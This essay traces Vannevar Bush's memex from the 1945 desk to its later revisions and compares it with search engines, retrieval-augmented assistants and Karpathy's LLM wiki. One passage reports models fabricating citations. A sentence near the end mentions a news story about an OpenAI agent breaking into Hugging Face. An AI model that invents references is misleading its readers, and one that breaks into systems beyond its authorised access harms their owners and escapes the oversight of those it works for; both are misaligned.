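# Vannevar Bush's Memex Reread in the Age of AI Assistants

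## What Bush proposed in 1945 and how he later changed it

The memex is an imaginary machine that the American engineer Vannevar Bush (1890–1974) described in a magazine essay in July 1945. It was to be a desk that stored a person's books, records and letters on microfilm, displayed any of them on a screen, and let the owner join any two of them with a permanent link. Nobody built one, but pioneers of hypertext (text that readers move through by following links) referred back to the idea. Commentators have since compared it with search engines, note-taking programs and language-model assistants, which are programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that answer requests in ordinary language and can carry out tasks.

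Bush proposed that the memex would find material, link it, and relieve its owner of routine thought. His purpose was what engineers later called augmentation, using a machine so that a person can understand, judge or create more than before. The alternative is replacement, where the machine does the thinking and the person's understanding or judgment is no longer necessary.

### The problem of selection

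Bush had built the Differential Analyzer, a mechanical computer for solving differential equations, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). During the Second World War he directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated the work of some six thousand scientists. As the war was ending, he proposed that scientists turn to making the scientific record easier to use, because researchers were producing findings faster than anyone could absorb them. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) blamed this less on the volume of research than on the tools for getting through it, which had not changed since "the days of square-rigged ships". His example was Gregor Mendel, whose laws of genetics were lost for a generation because his publication did not reach the few people who could understand and extend them. Bush had no doubt that important work was still being lost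 in this way.

Bush did not worry much about storage. Microfilm could already shrink a page twentyfold in each direction and still give a clear image when enlarged. He assumed a hundredfold reduction in the future, which would cut the area of a page, and so the bulk of a library, by a factor of ten thousand. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would then fit in a matchbox, and a million volumes in one end of a desk.

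Bush called retrieving the right item "selection," and he thought the usual way of doing it was artificial. A library files an item in one place, alphabetically or numerically, and the reader traces it down from class to subclass. To find the next item, the reader has to climb back out and start down a new path. Memory, as Bush understood it, jumps straight from one item to whatever that item suggests. He did not expect a machine to match the mind's speed or flexibility, but he did expect its records to last longer, since memories fade. Barnet (2008), in *The Technical Evolution of Vannevar Bush's Memex*, points out that his two paragraphs on indexing and association are the only block of text he kept word for word through the versions of 1939, 1945 and 1967.

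### How the desk works

The memex looks like an ordinary desk with slanting translucent screens on top, a keyboard, and some buttons and levers. The film sits in one end. The owner buys most of its contents ready-made, such as books, newspapers and periodicals. To add a handwritten note, photograph or memorandum, the owner lays it on a transparent plate on the desktop and presses a lever, and the machine photographs it onto the next blank stretch of film. Bush estimated that someone who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill the store.

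To consult a book, the owner types its code and the title page appears on a screen. One keystroke projects a code book that lists the codes. Pushing a lever to the right runs through the pages just slowly enough to recognise each one. Pushing it further moves ten pages at a time, then a hundred, and pushing it left runs backwards. A button jumps to the first page of the index. The owner can keep one item on display while calling up another, and can write comments in the margin with a stylus.

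So far this is a very fast filing cabinet, and Bush himself called it conventional. What he called "the essential feature of the memex" is the link, and he was quite specific about how the owner makes one:

1. The owner names a trail, enters the name in the code book and types it on the keyboard.
2. The owner brings up two items side by side. At the foot of each is a row of blank code spaces, and a pointer marks one space on each item.
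3. The owner taps a single key. The code word appears in both spaces, and out of view the machine adds a pattern of dots for a photocell to read. The dots on each item give the index number of the other.
4. From then on, whenever either item is on the screen, a button below the code space brings up its partner.

An associative trail is a named, permanent chain of such links. The owner replays it with a lever like the one used to turn pages, as if the items had been bound into a new book. Each item can belong to any number of trails.

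In Bush's example, a memex owner wants to know why the short Turkish bow apparently outdid the English longbow in the skirmishes of the Crusades. The owner finds a sketchy encyclopedia article, leaves it on the screen, and links it to a relevant passage in a history book. The owner then adds more items to this trail, along with occasional comments. Because the elasticity of the available materials turns out to have had a lot to do with the result, the owner starts a side trail through textbooks and tables of physical constants and adds a page of handwritten analysis. Several years later, a friend remarks on how strangely people resist innovations. The owner remembers that the Europeans failed to adopt the Turkish bow even though they were outranged, and brings up the old trail with a few keystrokes. The machine photographs the whole trail, and the owner gives the copy to the friend, who puts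 it into another memex and links it to a more general trail there.

The trail about archery later proves useful for a question about resistance to new ideas, and it reaches somebody else with its maker's notes still attached. Bush expected publishers to issue encyclopedias with trails already running through them. He also expected people he called trail blazers to make a profession of building useful trails through the common record, and a master to leave disciples the scaffolding of the work as well as its results.

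### What readers have added

Much of what people credit to the memex is missing from the 1945 text. Landow (1992), reviewing James Nyce and Paul Kahn's essay collection *From Memex to Hypertext*, describes a chapter in which Linda Smith traced how later authors cited Bush. Few of the citations showed much grasp of what he had proposed. Landow adds that readers tend to find their own ideas confirmed in his proposal. Simpson, Renear and colleagues (1996) similarly complain in *50 Years After "As We May Think"* that most of the recent references to Bush call him the inventor of hypertext and say nothing more.

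Later accounts of the memex most often exaggerate its scale. In the lecture *What Next?*, Gray (1999), a leading database researcher, attributed to Bush the vision of "a machine that stored all human knowledge". Bush's definition is much smaller in scope. He described a device in which an individual stores their own books, records and communications. Barnet stresses that in every version the memex is primarily a private device, not a public database. Bush did care about the common record, and his trail blazers work only on that record, but their trails reach the memex's owner as film, to be stored in the desk with everything else. The essay describes no network and does not suggest that a correction to one copy of a trail would reach the others.

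The memex Bush proposed in 1945 does not suggest connections. Someone has to have both items on the screen, decide that they belong together, and press the key, so a trail records judgments that a person has already made.

The memex also cannot search the text it stores, because its photocells read dots rather than words. Bush knew about machines that select by attribute. In the same essay he describes a punched-card sorter that lists every factory employee who lives in Trenton and knows Spanish, and he had already started work on the Rapid Selector, a machine for searching coded microfilm. Yet the memex owner has only codes, trails and the page-turning lever, and finds the article on bows by leafing through an encyclopedia. A biologist who had never heard of Mendel could have had Mendel's paper on film inside the desk and still not come across it, unless a colleague or a trail blazer had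 already made a trail to it. Bush complained of this very loss, but the remedy in his essay depends more on other people's labour than on the machine.

Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", argued in *As We Will Think* (1972) that readers had wrongly taken Bush's essay for a contribution to information retrieval, when Bush "rejected indexing" and proposed new forms of interwoven documents. Nelson is right about Bush's emphasis, but "rejected" is too strong. Bush kept what he called "the usual scheme of indexing" for calling up books, and each memex link works by storing an index number, so association in the memex depends on an index. Memex links are also coarser than modern ones. Barnet and Tofts note in *Too Dimensional* that a memex link joins one frame of microfilm to another, whereas a modern hypertext link can point to a single word, phrase or image.

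Modern readers assume without noticing that the memex was a computer. Buckland (1992), in *Emanuel Goldberg, Electronic Document Retrieval, And Vannevar Bush's Memex*, calls that view "unhistorical". He says Bush wrote the paper in 1939, when engineers were only beginning to invent digital computers, and that it had nothing to do with those or with Bush's own analogue computers. Barnet disagrees, and traces the memex back through the film-searching machines to the Differential Analyzer. The memex's parts support Buckland, since the desk contains film, photocells and dot codes and none of the Analyzer's spinning discs. Barnet's better evidence is that Bush used the same method for both machines. He had built the Analyzer by combining existing components into one machine that took over a technique people used to carry out in their heads, and he proposed to do that again with the memex.

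### The memex that learns

Bush kept revising the memex for another twenty-five years, but most modern readers skip the revisions. The main texts are "Memex II", "Memex Revisited" (1967) and a passage in his memoir *Pieces of the Action* (1970). Barnet dates "Memex II" to 1959, while the bibliography in Monoskop's *Vannevar Bush* lists it as a manuscript draft from August 1957. Nyce and Kahn included it in their 1991 collection, and Barnet's account of the later machine draws on the texts in that collection.

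In 1945 a trail stayed exactly as its owner had made it. In "Memex Revisited", the machine observes which items its owner tends to associate and extends the trails accordingly. After observing for a while, it can also take an instruction to search for material and build a new trail, and do so later, "even when the owner was not there". In the adaptive memex, heavily used trails "become emphasized", as Bush put it in the memoir, and neglected ones fade. This reverses one of the original selling points, since in 1945 Bush had counted fading among the defects of human memory and promised that the owner's trails would be free of it. Microfilm would have made the change impossible anyway, because a photographed dot stays where it is. By 1967 Bush was looking to magnetic tape, which a machine can erase and record again.

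Bush took the idea of a machine that learns from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had once worked on the Differential Analyzer. Shannon had built a mechanical mouse that ran through a maze. In "Memex II", Bush describes how the mouse bumps into a wall on its first run, turns and tries again until it gets through. Put back at the entrance, it makes every turn correctly. The model is appealing because a maze run is a kind of trail, and the mouse keeps the good turns and drops the bad ones. But the mouse only learns to repeat a route it has already completed, whereas a memex that builds a new trail has to judge whether an item its owner has never linked belongs with the others. Barnet observes that Bush's published work contained fewer and fewer engineering details by this time, so the learning memex is much more speculative than the desk of 1945, for which he had specified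 the levers.

Though only a wish, the adaptive memex is remarkably close to present-day software. Tim Oren, a hypertext researcher whose chapter Landow summarises, argued that it acts as what programmers call an agent, and that its changing in the user's absence upsets the usual assumptions about computing. The adaptive memex also spares its owner from making every link by hand, as the original design required. Readers who see a modern assistant in Bush's work have a fair case if they mean the memex of 1967, but they usually quote the 1945 version.

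"Memex II" makes a stranger proposal, that while the owner shapes the machine, the machine "remolds the trails of the user's brain". Bush thought that repetition would vaguely duplicate the trails on file in the owner's memory, and that the brain cells would reconnect to make better use of the machine's large explicit store. He had some grounds for thinking that people learn from machines. A mechanic who helped to build the Differential Analyzer had picked up the fundamentals of calculus from handling it, without any formal teaching, and in Bush's phrase had the subject "under his skin". When the army wanted to hire the man at a machinist's wage to help with its own copy, Bush insisted that it take him on as a consultant. This is a single anecdote, and learning how a mechanism behaves is different from having one's memory rearranged by a filing system. Bush left the claim about brain cells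 out of the 1967 essay. "Memex II" itself had already limited the machine's role to repetitive thought, reserving creative work for people.

In the same text, Bush asked whether a son could "inherit the memex of his father" and go on from there. He hoped that some of what a great thinker had worked out would survive the decay of the thinker's brain, and that humanity might develop leaders wise enough to save the world from its follies. He considered this more important than conquering disease. The hope grows out of his 1945 remark about masters and disciples, but it is hard to reconcile with the fading of unused trails. If the machine lets trails fade once the father stops using them, the son inherits the father's habits, and the abandoned lines of thought, which might be the ones worth resuming, have faded the most.

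### Bush and the digital computer

Bush stayed with analogue devices through all these revisions. Such devices work by physical resemblance to the thing they represent, as when the rotation of a wheel in the Differential Analyzer stood for the area under a curve. By 1950 the Analyzer sat unused in a storeroom, and in 1951 the US Census Bureau took delivery of UNIVAC, a digital computer that stored its own program. For the memory of "Memex II", Bush proposed organic crystals. The first part of a code would select a crystal, the next part a level within it, and the rest the individual item. In a later essay, "Science Pauses", he objected that the brain does not work "by reducing everything to indices and computation". He wanted a machine that mirrored the way he believed people remember, which digital storage did not do.

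In his memoir, Bush wrote of the 1945 essay, "No memex could have been built when that article appeared." He said he had spent the following quarter-century watching electronics, physics, chemistry and logic for anything that might make one possible. Yet he kept away from the digital machines that a new generation was building, because he "could not possibly catch up with new techniques" and did not intend to look foolish. Barnet and Tofts suggest that this distance from digital computing may be why nobody ever built the memex to his design.

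## Finding material, from microfilm codes to language models

Bush thought indexing was artificial and wanted a machine to select by association instead. Engineers have since built many machines for finding documents. One of the earliest, Bush's own, selected by index code.

### The Rapid Selector

In the 1945 essay, Bush described two kinds of mechanical selection. A punched-card sorter examines every item in turn. An automatic telephone exchange uses each dialled digit to narrow the choice, so it reaches one telephone in a million without checking the others. Bush expected microfilm and photocells to speed up the card sorter's method to a thousand items a second.

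That was also the speed Bush had planned for the Rapid Selector, which his team at MIT began in 1938 with $10,000 each from Eastman Kodak and National Cash Register. Barnet puts the design speed at 60,000 items a minute, at least 150 times faster than a mechanical tabulator. The machine would still have needed almost an hour and a half to search five million fingerprints, Bush's own example of a large file.

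The Selector was to run reels of 35 mm film past a photocell at six feet a second. The film carried document abstracts, each with a code beside it, and the user inserted a card with the code they wanted. When a code on the film matched the card, a lamp flashed for a millionth of a second and copied the abstract while the film kept moving.

In practice the film warped under heat and tension, and the codes no longer lined up with the card. The team had no working machine until the autumn of 1943. It was then rushed to Washington to help with Japanese codes, but it was so unreliable that it went straight into storage. After the war, former students of Bush built a new version, which the librarian Ralph Shaw publicised in 1949 before giving it up as unsatisfactory. As late as 1961, an experimental selector managed only 15,000 codes a minute.

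Better film would have fixed the warping but not the problem with the codes. Barnet reports that Bush's group was so taken with the speed of the film that it gave little attention to coding schemes. With poor codes, the Selector would have delivered the wrong abstracts, however fast the film ran. A photocell can only match a code that somebody has already assigned, and to assign it well, that person has to read the document and guess what future readers will want it for.

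### Goldberg and Otlet

Emanuel Goldberg, who ran the camera company Zeiss Ikon in Dresden, built such a machine before Bush did, according to Buckland's *Emanuel Goldberg, Electronic Document Retrieval, And Vannevar Bush's Memex*. Goldberg had a design by May 1927, demonstrated a prototype at a photography congress in 1931, and obtained a US patent that December.

Bush probably did not copy Goldberg. In Goldberg's design, the dark dots on the film cover the holes in the search card, so a match blocks all the light and a single photocell registers the darkness. Bush's design needed a separate photocell for every position and had to detect the right combination of signals. Buckland suggests that Bush would have used the simpler method if he had known of it, and one of Bush's research assistants did not recall anyone mentioning Goldberg. But the Kodak laboratories knew about Goldberg's selector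 before Kodak funded Bush, and Buckland doubts that Bush came up with the general idea himself.

Goldberg is also obscure because Nazis assaulted him in 1933 and he fled Germany, and because the title of his patent, "Statistical machine", did not indicate that it was about finding documents. Micro-Histories' *Memory expanded* also credits him with the invention and says Bush was apparently unaware of the patent.

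The Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet had published a plan in 1934 for something larger. He listed seven operations for a set of connected machines, including turning speech into text, classifying documents automatically, and retrieving them on request. Another was to store each piece of data with its relationships to all the others in its group. Otlet called the result "a veritable mechanical and collective brain". He also expected people to read library books at home by television, while the memex had no network.

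The Occasional Informationist's *Bush, Goldberg, Memex and the revision of history* (2010) summarises critics' harshest conclusion, that Bush's essay owed its influence more to his position than to its merits. The evidence supports part of this. Bush has no good claim to the microfilm selector, and Otlet was ahead of him on remote access and on stored relationships between documents. But Otlet's outline does not include a reader who makes a trail for a private purpose, names it, and hands a copy to a friend, so that part of the memex still looks like Bush's.

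### One question, three methods

The coding problem got much smaller when engineers stopped assigning codes and searched the words of the documents instead. Lesk's *The Seven Ages of Information Retrieval* describes how free-text searching arose in the 1960s and met immediate objections. One was that a human indexer would put every paper on cancer under one heading, while a machine that matched words would miss the papers that said "neoplasms". Cyril Cleverdon at Cranfield therefore measured both approaches by recall (the share of relevant documents that a search finds) and precision (the share of found documents that are relevant). His experiments and others by Gerard Salton found that free-text indexing did as well as manual indexing and cost far less. The collections were tiny, and the largest had only 1,400 abstracts, but the result held up well enough for word searching to take over.

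The question of Bush's memex owner makes a convenient test: why did the Turkish bow outrange the English longbow? Suppose the library holds four documents:

- A is an encyclopedia article on the Turkish bow and the longbow.
- B is a military history that uses the phrase "Ottoman composite recurves" and none of the query's main words.
- C is a report on a Turkish frigate with a damaged bow.
- D is a medical history about doctors who refused to wash their hands, which mentions archery only in a link to A.

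**A word index** lists every word in the collection with the documents that contain it. "Turkish" and "bow" each lead to A and C, and "longbow" leads to A alone. The search engine merges these lists and gives more weight to rare words, so A comes first. C, the frigate document, comes second because the index can't distinguish one kind of bow from another. B does not appear because it contains none of the three words.

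**Ranking by links** uses the structure of the web. The best-known method is PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page developed for Google in the late 1990s. The rank of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j)

where N is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page j that links to p, L(j) is the number of links on page j, and d is usually 0.85. Each page divides its own rank among the pages it links to, so a link from a highly ranked page is worth more. Suppose A and B link to each other, C links to B, and D links to A. A and B then each get a rank of 0.46, and C and D, which nobody links to, get 0.04. B contributes about 0.39 to A's rank, while D contributes 0.03. The ranks are the same whatever the query is, so a search engine has to combine them with a word index. Google also indexed the words of each link under the page it pointed to. If A's link to B includes the words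 "Turkish bow", a search can find B after all.

**An embedding** is a list of numbers that stands for a text, arranged so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which usually mean nothing individually. For illustration, suppose there are three, for archery, seafaring and medicine, and the query comes out as q = (0.9, 0.1, 0.0). The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

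cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (|q| × |x|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. For document B, this gives 0.63 / (0.906 × 0.728), or 0.96.

| Document | Query words in its text | PageRank | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: encyclopedia article | Turkish, bow, longbow | 0.46 | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.99 |
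| B: military history | none | 0.46 | (0.7, 0.0, 0.2) | 0.96 |
| C: frigate report | Turkish, bow | 0.04 | (0.2, 0.9, 0.0) | 0.32 |
| D: medical history | none | 0.04 | (0.0, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.01 |

The embedding finds B without any shared words and puts the frigate well below it.

Search engines therefore succeeded through indexing, which Bush disparaged, on a scale he did not consider. His complaint is fair for library shelves, where a book stands in only one place. But a word index lists a document under every word in it, so a reader can find it by any of those words without working down through classes and subclasses. Buckland adds that Bush overlooked what librarians' indexes could already do, such as bringing related works together and pointing from one subject to another.

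Bush was more accurate about links. By the end of the 1980s, in Lesk's account, the researchers who relied on word statistics had "basically routed the Bush followers", who wanted detailed analysis of content. Then people began linking web pages by hand. PageRank counts those links, so it depends on associations that people had already made. This also weakens one of Buckland's objections to the memex. He argued in 1992 that one person's trails would rarely suit anyone else, because people disagree about what is relevant and change their minds as they learn. That may be true of a single trail, but the combined links of millions of people turned out to be very useful to strangers.

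### Similarity is not association

Document D does worst in the table, yet Bush's memex owner would have wanted it later, when a friend's remark about how people resist innovations brought the Turkish bow to mind. Doctors who would not wash their hands are another example of that resistance. The two texts have almost no subject matter in common, and the connection between them is useful only to someone with a purpose that links them. A search for "useful inventions that people rejected" might well find both documents, but whoever types it has already made the association. A memex trail also records that judgement, often with a comment, while a cosine of 0.96 doesn't show why two documents match.

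Gray missed this difference in his 1999 lecture. He credited Bush with "association search", which he defined as finding documents that meet some similarity criteria. Bush's "selection by association" means following a link that a person has made. The closest thing in the essay to Gray's version is the card sorter that lists employees by attribute, which Bush gave as an example of the older method. Gray also described the memex as a desk that held "a billion books". In the condensed text that Micro-Histories reproduces, one end of a desk holds a million volumes. The billion books are Bush's estimate of everything printed since the invention of movable type, which he said would fit in a moving van.

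Similarity search can still serve Bush's purpose better than his trails do. His example of a lost discovery was Mendel's paper, which hardly anyone cited, so link ranking would have left it near the bottom. An English word search would have missed it too, because it was in German and predated the word "genetics". An embedding model that handles both languages could match it to a question about inheritance on the first attempt, whereas a trail to it would have needed someone who had already read it.

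Nelson suggested in 1972 that information retrieval systems "of the kinds now popular" might "see less use than anticipated", because readers would move through linked documents instead. Linked documents are now common, and the network that delivers them is roughly the one he imagined, but most people find those documents through a search engine, which is itself an information retrieval system. His wording makes the prediction easier to defend, since the specialist systems of 1972 did give way to easier ones, although the newer systems kept the basic method of indexing documents by content.

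### From finding documents to answering questions

Gray's lecture is a better guide to later developments than to Bush's own writing. Two of the three research goals he set under Bush's name are versions of the memex. A "Personal Memex" would record everything a person sees and hears and return any item on request, without analysing it. A "World Memex" would answer questions about a body of text and summarise it "as precisely and quickly as a human expert in that field". He wanted the same for music, images, art and cinema, and he suspected the problem was as hard as artificial intelligence.

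Meta tried something close to the World Memex in November 2022. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) introduced a language model for science, quoting Bush's complaint that publication had outrun "our present ability to make real use of the record". They noted that researchers were submitting 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv, and argued that search engines only point to knowledge, which people must then organise with great effort. Galactica would hold the literature in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Its training text included 48 million papers and other scientific documents. They hoped it would find hidden connections between studies and write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles, and they expected such models to become the next way people reach scientific knowledge.

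Taylor and colleagues also tested whether the model could name the right source. They had marked every citation in the training text so that the model learned to predict which paper belonged at a given point. The largest version named the correct paper for 51.9% of 644 machine-learning concepts, compared with 30.9% for a word index and 27.6% for an embedding search tuned for the task. For 110 concepts from other fields, the scores were 69.1%, 17.3% and 11.8%, respectively. On 1,869 citations from real papers, the model matched the original author's choice 36.6% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the word index and 8.2% for the embedding search.

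Galactica beat the search methods but was still often wrong. The last test is somewhat harsh, since another paper may fit a sentence as well as the one its author cited. When a search engine fails, it returns a real but irrelevant paper, which the reader can check by opening it, whereas a model that writes references without looking them up can produce a convincing title for a paper that does not exist.

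Meta put a demonstration of Galactica online and took it down after three days. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) describes the outcry over text that sounded scientific but was false. Silicon Republic quoted a critic who warned that such text would slip into real submissions and be hard to detect. In a statement that Willison (2023) republished, a member of the eight-person team admitted to releasing "a base model without checks". The team had wanted to learn what scientists would ask. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that the gap between public expectations and the state of the research had been too big, and that Galactica made up less than other models. That may be true, but a tool for writing literature reviews should meet a higher standard than a chatbot. ChatGPT came out two weeks later with the same weakness and soon had an estimated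 100 million users.

Taylor and colleagues had already seen "the strong case for using retrieval augmentation", the likely remedy, because a model's weights are a poor place to keep fine details such as the sequence of one protein. Retrieval-augmented generation brings back the index that Galactica was meant to replace. Software divides the documents into passages and indexes them by words, embeddings or both. When a question arrives, it fetches the closest passages and gives them to the language model, which writes an answer from them and cites them.

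Retrieval greatly reduces invented references. Asai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o made up 78% to 90% of its citations without retrieval. Their own system, OpenScholar, searched 45 million papers and cited about as accurately as human experts. However, a real reference may still not support the sentence it follows. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which search repeatedly and then write a report. Depending on the system, 40% to 80% of citations supported their statements. Companies have since replaced the models in both tests with stronger ones, so the exact figures are out of date. The distinction still matters because a reader can check that a paper exists in a few seconds, but needs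 much longer to check that it supports a claim.

For text, assistants have now met much of Gray's goal. They are far faster than any expert. In a study by Asai and colleagues, specialists preferred OpenScholar's answers to research questions, generated with GPT-4o, over other experts' answers 70% of the time. Assistants are weaker on precision, since an expert who cites a paper has usually read it and can be held accountable for representing it accurately.

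### The record keeps growing

Bush wanted better selection because scientists were publishing more than they could read. Language models now help scientists find papers, but they also help them write new ones, which could cancel the benefit.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how AI use relates to research output. They trained a language model to recognise research that used AI methods and applied it to 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Across science as a whole, AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a shift towards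 data-rich fields.

These are correlations, and ambitious or well-funded scientists may have taken up AI sooner. Much of the research also predates ChatGPT and used AI to analyse data, so the study is weak evidence about literature search or writing assistants. The study does raise a problem that Bush did not consider. He worried that readers would miss work as important as Mendel's in the mass of publications. If research crowds into the subjects with the most data, fewer people will be working in other subjects where such discoveries might be made.

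By November 2026, the public list of submissions to STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, showed 1,665 papers, up from about 800 submissions for each of the two previous editions. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee explained that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

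## Linking material, and who does the work

A search ends once the reader has the documents. The owner of Bush's memex would then link them together, which Bush thought was more important than finding them. Web pages are full of links, and so are personal knowledge tools, the programs people use to keep and link their own notes and sources. But neither kind of link does everything Bush wanted from an associative trail.

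### Trails and links

Obsidian, a popular note-taking app, keeps each note as a text file in a folder on the user's computer. The user links to another note by typing its name between double square brackets.

| | Memex trail | Web link | Link in Obsidian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The owner, a friend or a trail blazer | The author of the page it starts from | The owner of the notes |
| Who controls it | The owner of the desk | Whoever runs the site it starts from | The owner of the notes |
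| How long it lasts | Permanently | Until someone moves or deletes the page it leads to | As long as both files exist |
| Direction | Both ways | One way | One way, but the program lists the links back |
| Order | A fixed sequence | None | None, unless the owner writes a list |
| How to hand it on | Copy the trail and everything on it | Send the address | Copy the files |

Memex trails last because the owner has a copy of everything on them, and a friend who receives a trail receives the documents too. A web link is only an address, so it takes almost no effort to make or pass on, but it can stop working at any time.

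Later tools mostly dropped the order of the items. *The Rise of the Trail Blazers*, a 2023 essay on the blog kottke.org, likens the memex to a browser history that its user could refine, order and share, and concludes that nothing like it exists. That is slightly overstated, since anyone can publish a list of links with comments. But readers usually have to return to such a list after each item, while in Bush's design a lever brought up the next item directly.

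### What the 1995 symposium found missing

In October 1995, Brown University and MIT held a symposium for the essay's fiftieth anniversary. Several speakers were already disappointed with the web, which was a few years old.

Simpson and colleagues report that Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, designed it for small, scattered teams to work together, and that in his first version making a link was as easy as following one. Commercial browsers then turned the web into a medium for publishing finished pages. Readers could no longer record a connection between two pages on either of them, whereas the memex owner does this with a single key.

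Ted Nelson wanted links that readers could follow in both directions, and "transclusion", in which a passage that appears in several documents stays connected to all its appearances. According to Memex and Beyond's *Notes from the Panels*, he told the audience that this was the answer and that "it doesn't matter what the question is." Under his plan, anyone could reuse any passage, and the software would automatically fetch it from its owner and pay for it. Berners-Lee replied that systems that constrain people's behavior do not catch on, and that hypertext worked because it left people free.

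Berners-Lee was right, at least about what people would adopt. A two-way link between websites requires the second site to keep a record of every page that points to it. Bush could promise two-way links because both items were in the same desk, and Obsidian can show backlinks because all the notes are in one folder.

Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse and built an early hypertext system, told Nelson there was "a lot more to it than that". He was thinking of how groups develop knowledge together. Lee Sproull, a professor of management, similarly complained that Bush treated discovery as solitary work and sharing as something that happens afterwards. Simpson and colleagues defend Bush, arguing that he had spent his career managing teams and took collaboration for granted. But the archery example supports Sproull, because the friend gets a finished copy of the trail and the two men never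 work on it together.

Lesk thought designers had neglected the personal side of Bush's proposal. Scientists who need information look in their own notes first, then ask a colleague, and turn to journals much less often. Yet most people had better tools for searching the printed literature than for searching their own notes. In his talk, transcribed in InfiniteMIT's *MIT/Brown Vannevar Bush Symposium* (1995), he also worried about who would sort the good material on the internet from the trash. He wanted librarians, or "trailblazers", to have higher status, and took hope from accountants, who had gone on to run the major corporations after computers made skill at arithmetic worthless.

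Trail blazing has not become a profession under that name. *The Rise of the Trail Blazers* calls Bush's description of trail blazers the most beautiful definition of a journalist in this century. The description fits journalists who guide readers through the documents behind a story. But journalists choose their trails for a general audience, so these trails seldom answer the particular question a memex owner would have.

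### Storing everything

Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, took up the personal side of the memex. He began scanning his papers in the late 1990s and later stored his letters, photographs, e-mail, phone calls and the web pages he visited. His project, MyLifeBits, put all of this in one searchable database. A 2002 paper about it was subtitled "Fulfilling the Memex Vision". The project resembles the Personal Memex that his colleague Gray had set as a research goal. Bell could add comments and links, but automatic recording adds material much faster than a person can link it.

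People struggle to organise even much smaller collections. *Searching Personal Collections* (Bendersky, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1996 study of twenty office workers and their e-mail. Many found filing hard because they had to guess what they would want later. Some tidied up only every few months, and more than half of their folders were too vague or too narrow to be of any use. A memex owner has to make the same guess with every trail, although a bad trail does less harm than a bad folder because the item can be on other trails too.

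### Karpathy's LLM wiki

On 4 April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *LLM Wiki*, a proposal for handing this work to a language model. The model writes and maintains a set of linked notes from sources the wiki's owner chooses (Karpathy, 2026). Karpathy contrasts this with retrieval-augmented generation, where the model has to piece the relevant passages together again for every question. In an LLM wiki, the model does most of that work when a source is added and saves the result.

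The wiki has three layers:

- **The sources** are the articles, papers and other files that the owner collects. The model reads them but never changes them.
- **The wiki** is a folder of text files that the model writes. They include summaries of sources, pages on people and concepts, comparisons and an overview.
- **The schema** is a file of rules. It tells the model how to lay out pages and what to do with a new source, and the owner and the model revise it as they go.

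Suppose that Bush's memex owner had such a wiki on resistance to new ideas, with a page that blames European conservatism for the failure to adopt the Turkish bow. The owner now finds an article which argues that the glue in these bows softened in damp weather. Adding the article is what Karpathy calls "ingest", and it might go like this:

1. The owner saves the article in the source folder and tells the model to process it.
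2. The model reads it and discusses the main points with the owner, who can say what to emphasise.
3. The model writes a summary page and lists it in the index, a catalogue with one line for each page.
4. It revises the pages on the Turkish bow, the longbow and resistance to innovation, and links them to the summary. On the last of these it notes that the new article contradicts the earlier explanation.
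5. It adds a dated entry to a log.

Karpathy says a single source might change 10 to 15 pages. He prefers to add sources one at a time and check the changes, but also allows adding many at once with less supervision.

The second operation is "query". The owner might ask which inventions people rejected for good reasons. The model reads the index, opens the relevant pages and writes an answer with citations. The owner can save this answer as a new page. The third, "lint", is a periodic check for contradictions, outdated claims, missing links and pages that nothing links to. According to Karpathy, the index is enough for finding material in a wiki with about 100 sources and a few hundred pages. A larger wiki needs a search engine.

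One of Karpathy's two claims about Bush is that his vision was closer to the LLM wiki than to the web, because it was private and actively curated, and treated the connections between documents as no less valuable than the documents. This is a fair description of the memex, and Lesk had said much the same about its personal side. But the LLM wiki has no trails in Bush's sense. Its links have no order, and most of what the owner reads is the model's prose, whereas a memex trail runs through the original documents.

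He also claims that, for Bush, "the part he couldn't solve was who does the maintenance", and that the model now handles it. He argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit, while a model does not get bored and can update 15 files in one pass. That is a good account of why wikis fail, but the 1945 memex had very little to maintain. Its documents were on film and its trails were permanent, so nobody had to keep summaries consistent. Bush left people the work of making the links.

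### A wiki of 1,440 pages

Casey Newton, a technology journalist who writes the newsletter Platformer, tried Karpathy's method on his own work. He had already spent years doing it by hand, keeping pages on slow-moving stories, such as the possibility of mass job losses from AI, and adding links to them as he read the news. As the pages multiplied, he fell behind and then became reluctant to start new ones. This fits Karpathy's explanation well.

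In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, Newton describes how he had Claude build the wiki from everything Platformer had published since 2020. Each morning he saves a selection of news stories, and a script has the model incorporate them into it. After just over a month, the wiki had more than 1,440 pages. The longest are of little day-to-day use. The page on Meta, for example, has over 12,000 words and more than 1,300 links.

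The wiki helped most with a complicated story about an OpenAI agent that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The story changed every few days, and before writing or recording a podcast, Newton reread the page and opened the original sources to check that the model had not invented anything. He says this saved him "tons of time". The wiki also gave him ideas. When he saw several recent stories on its page about AI and Congress, he pitched the subject as a podcast segment.

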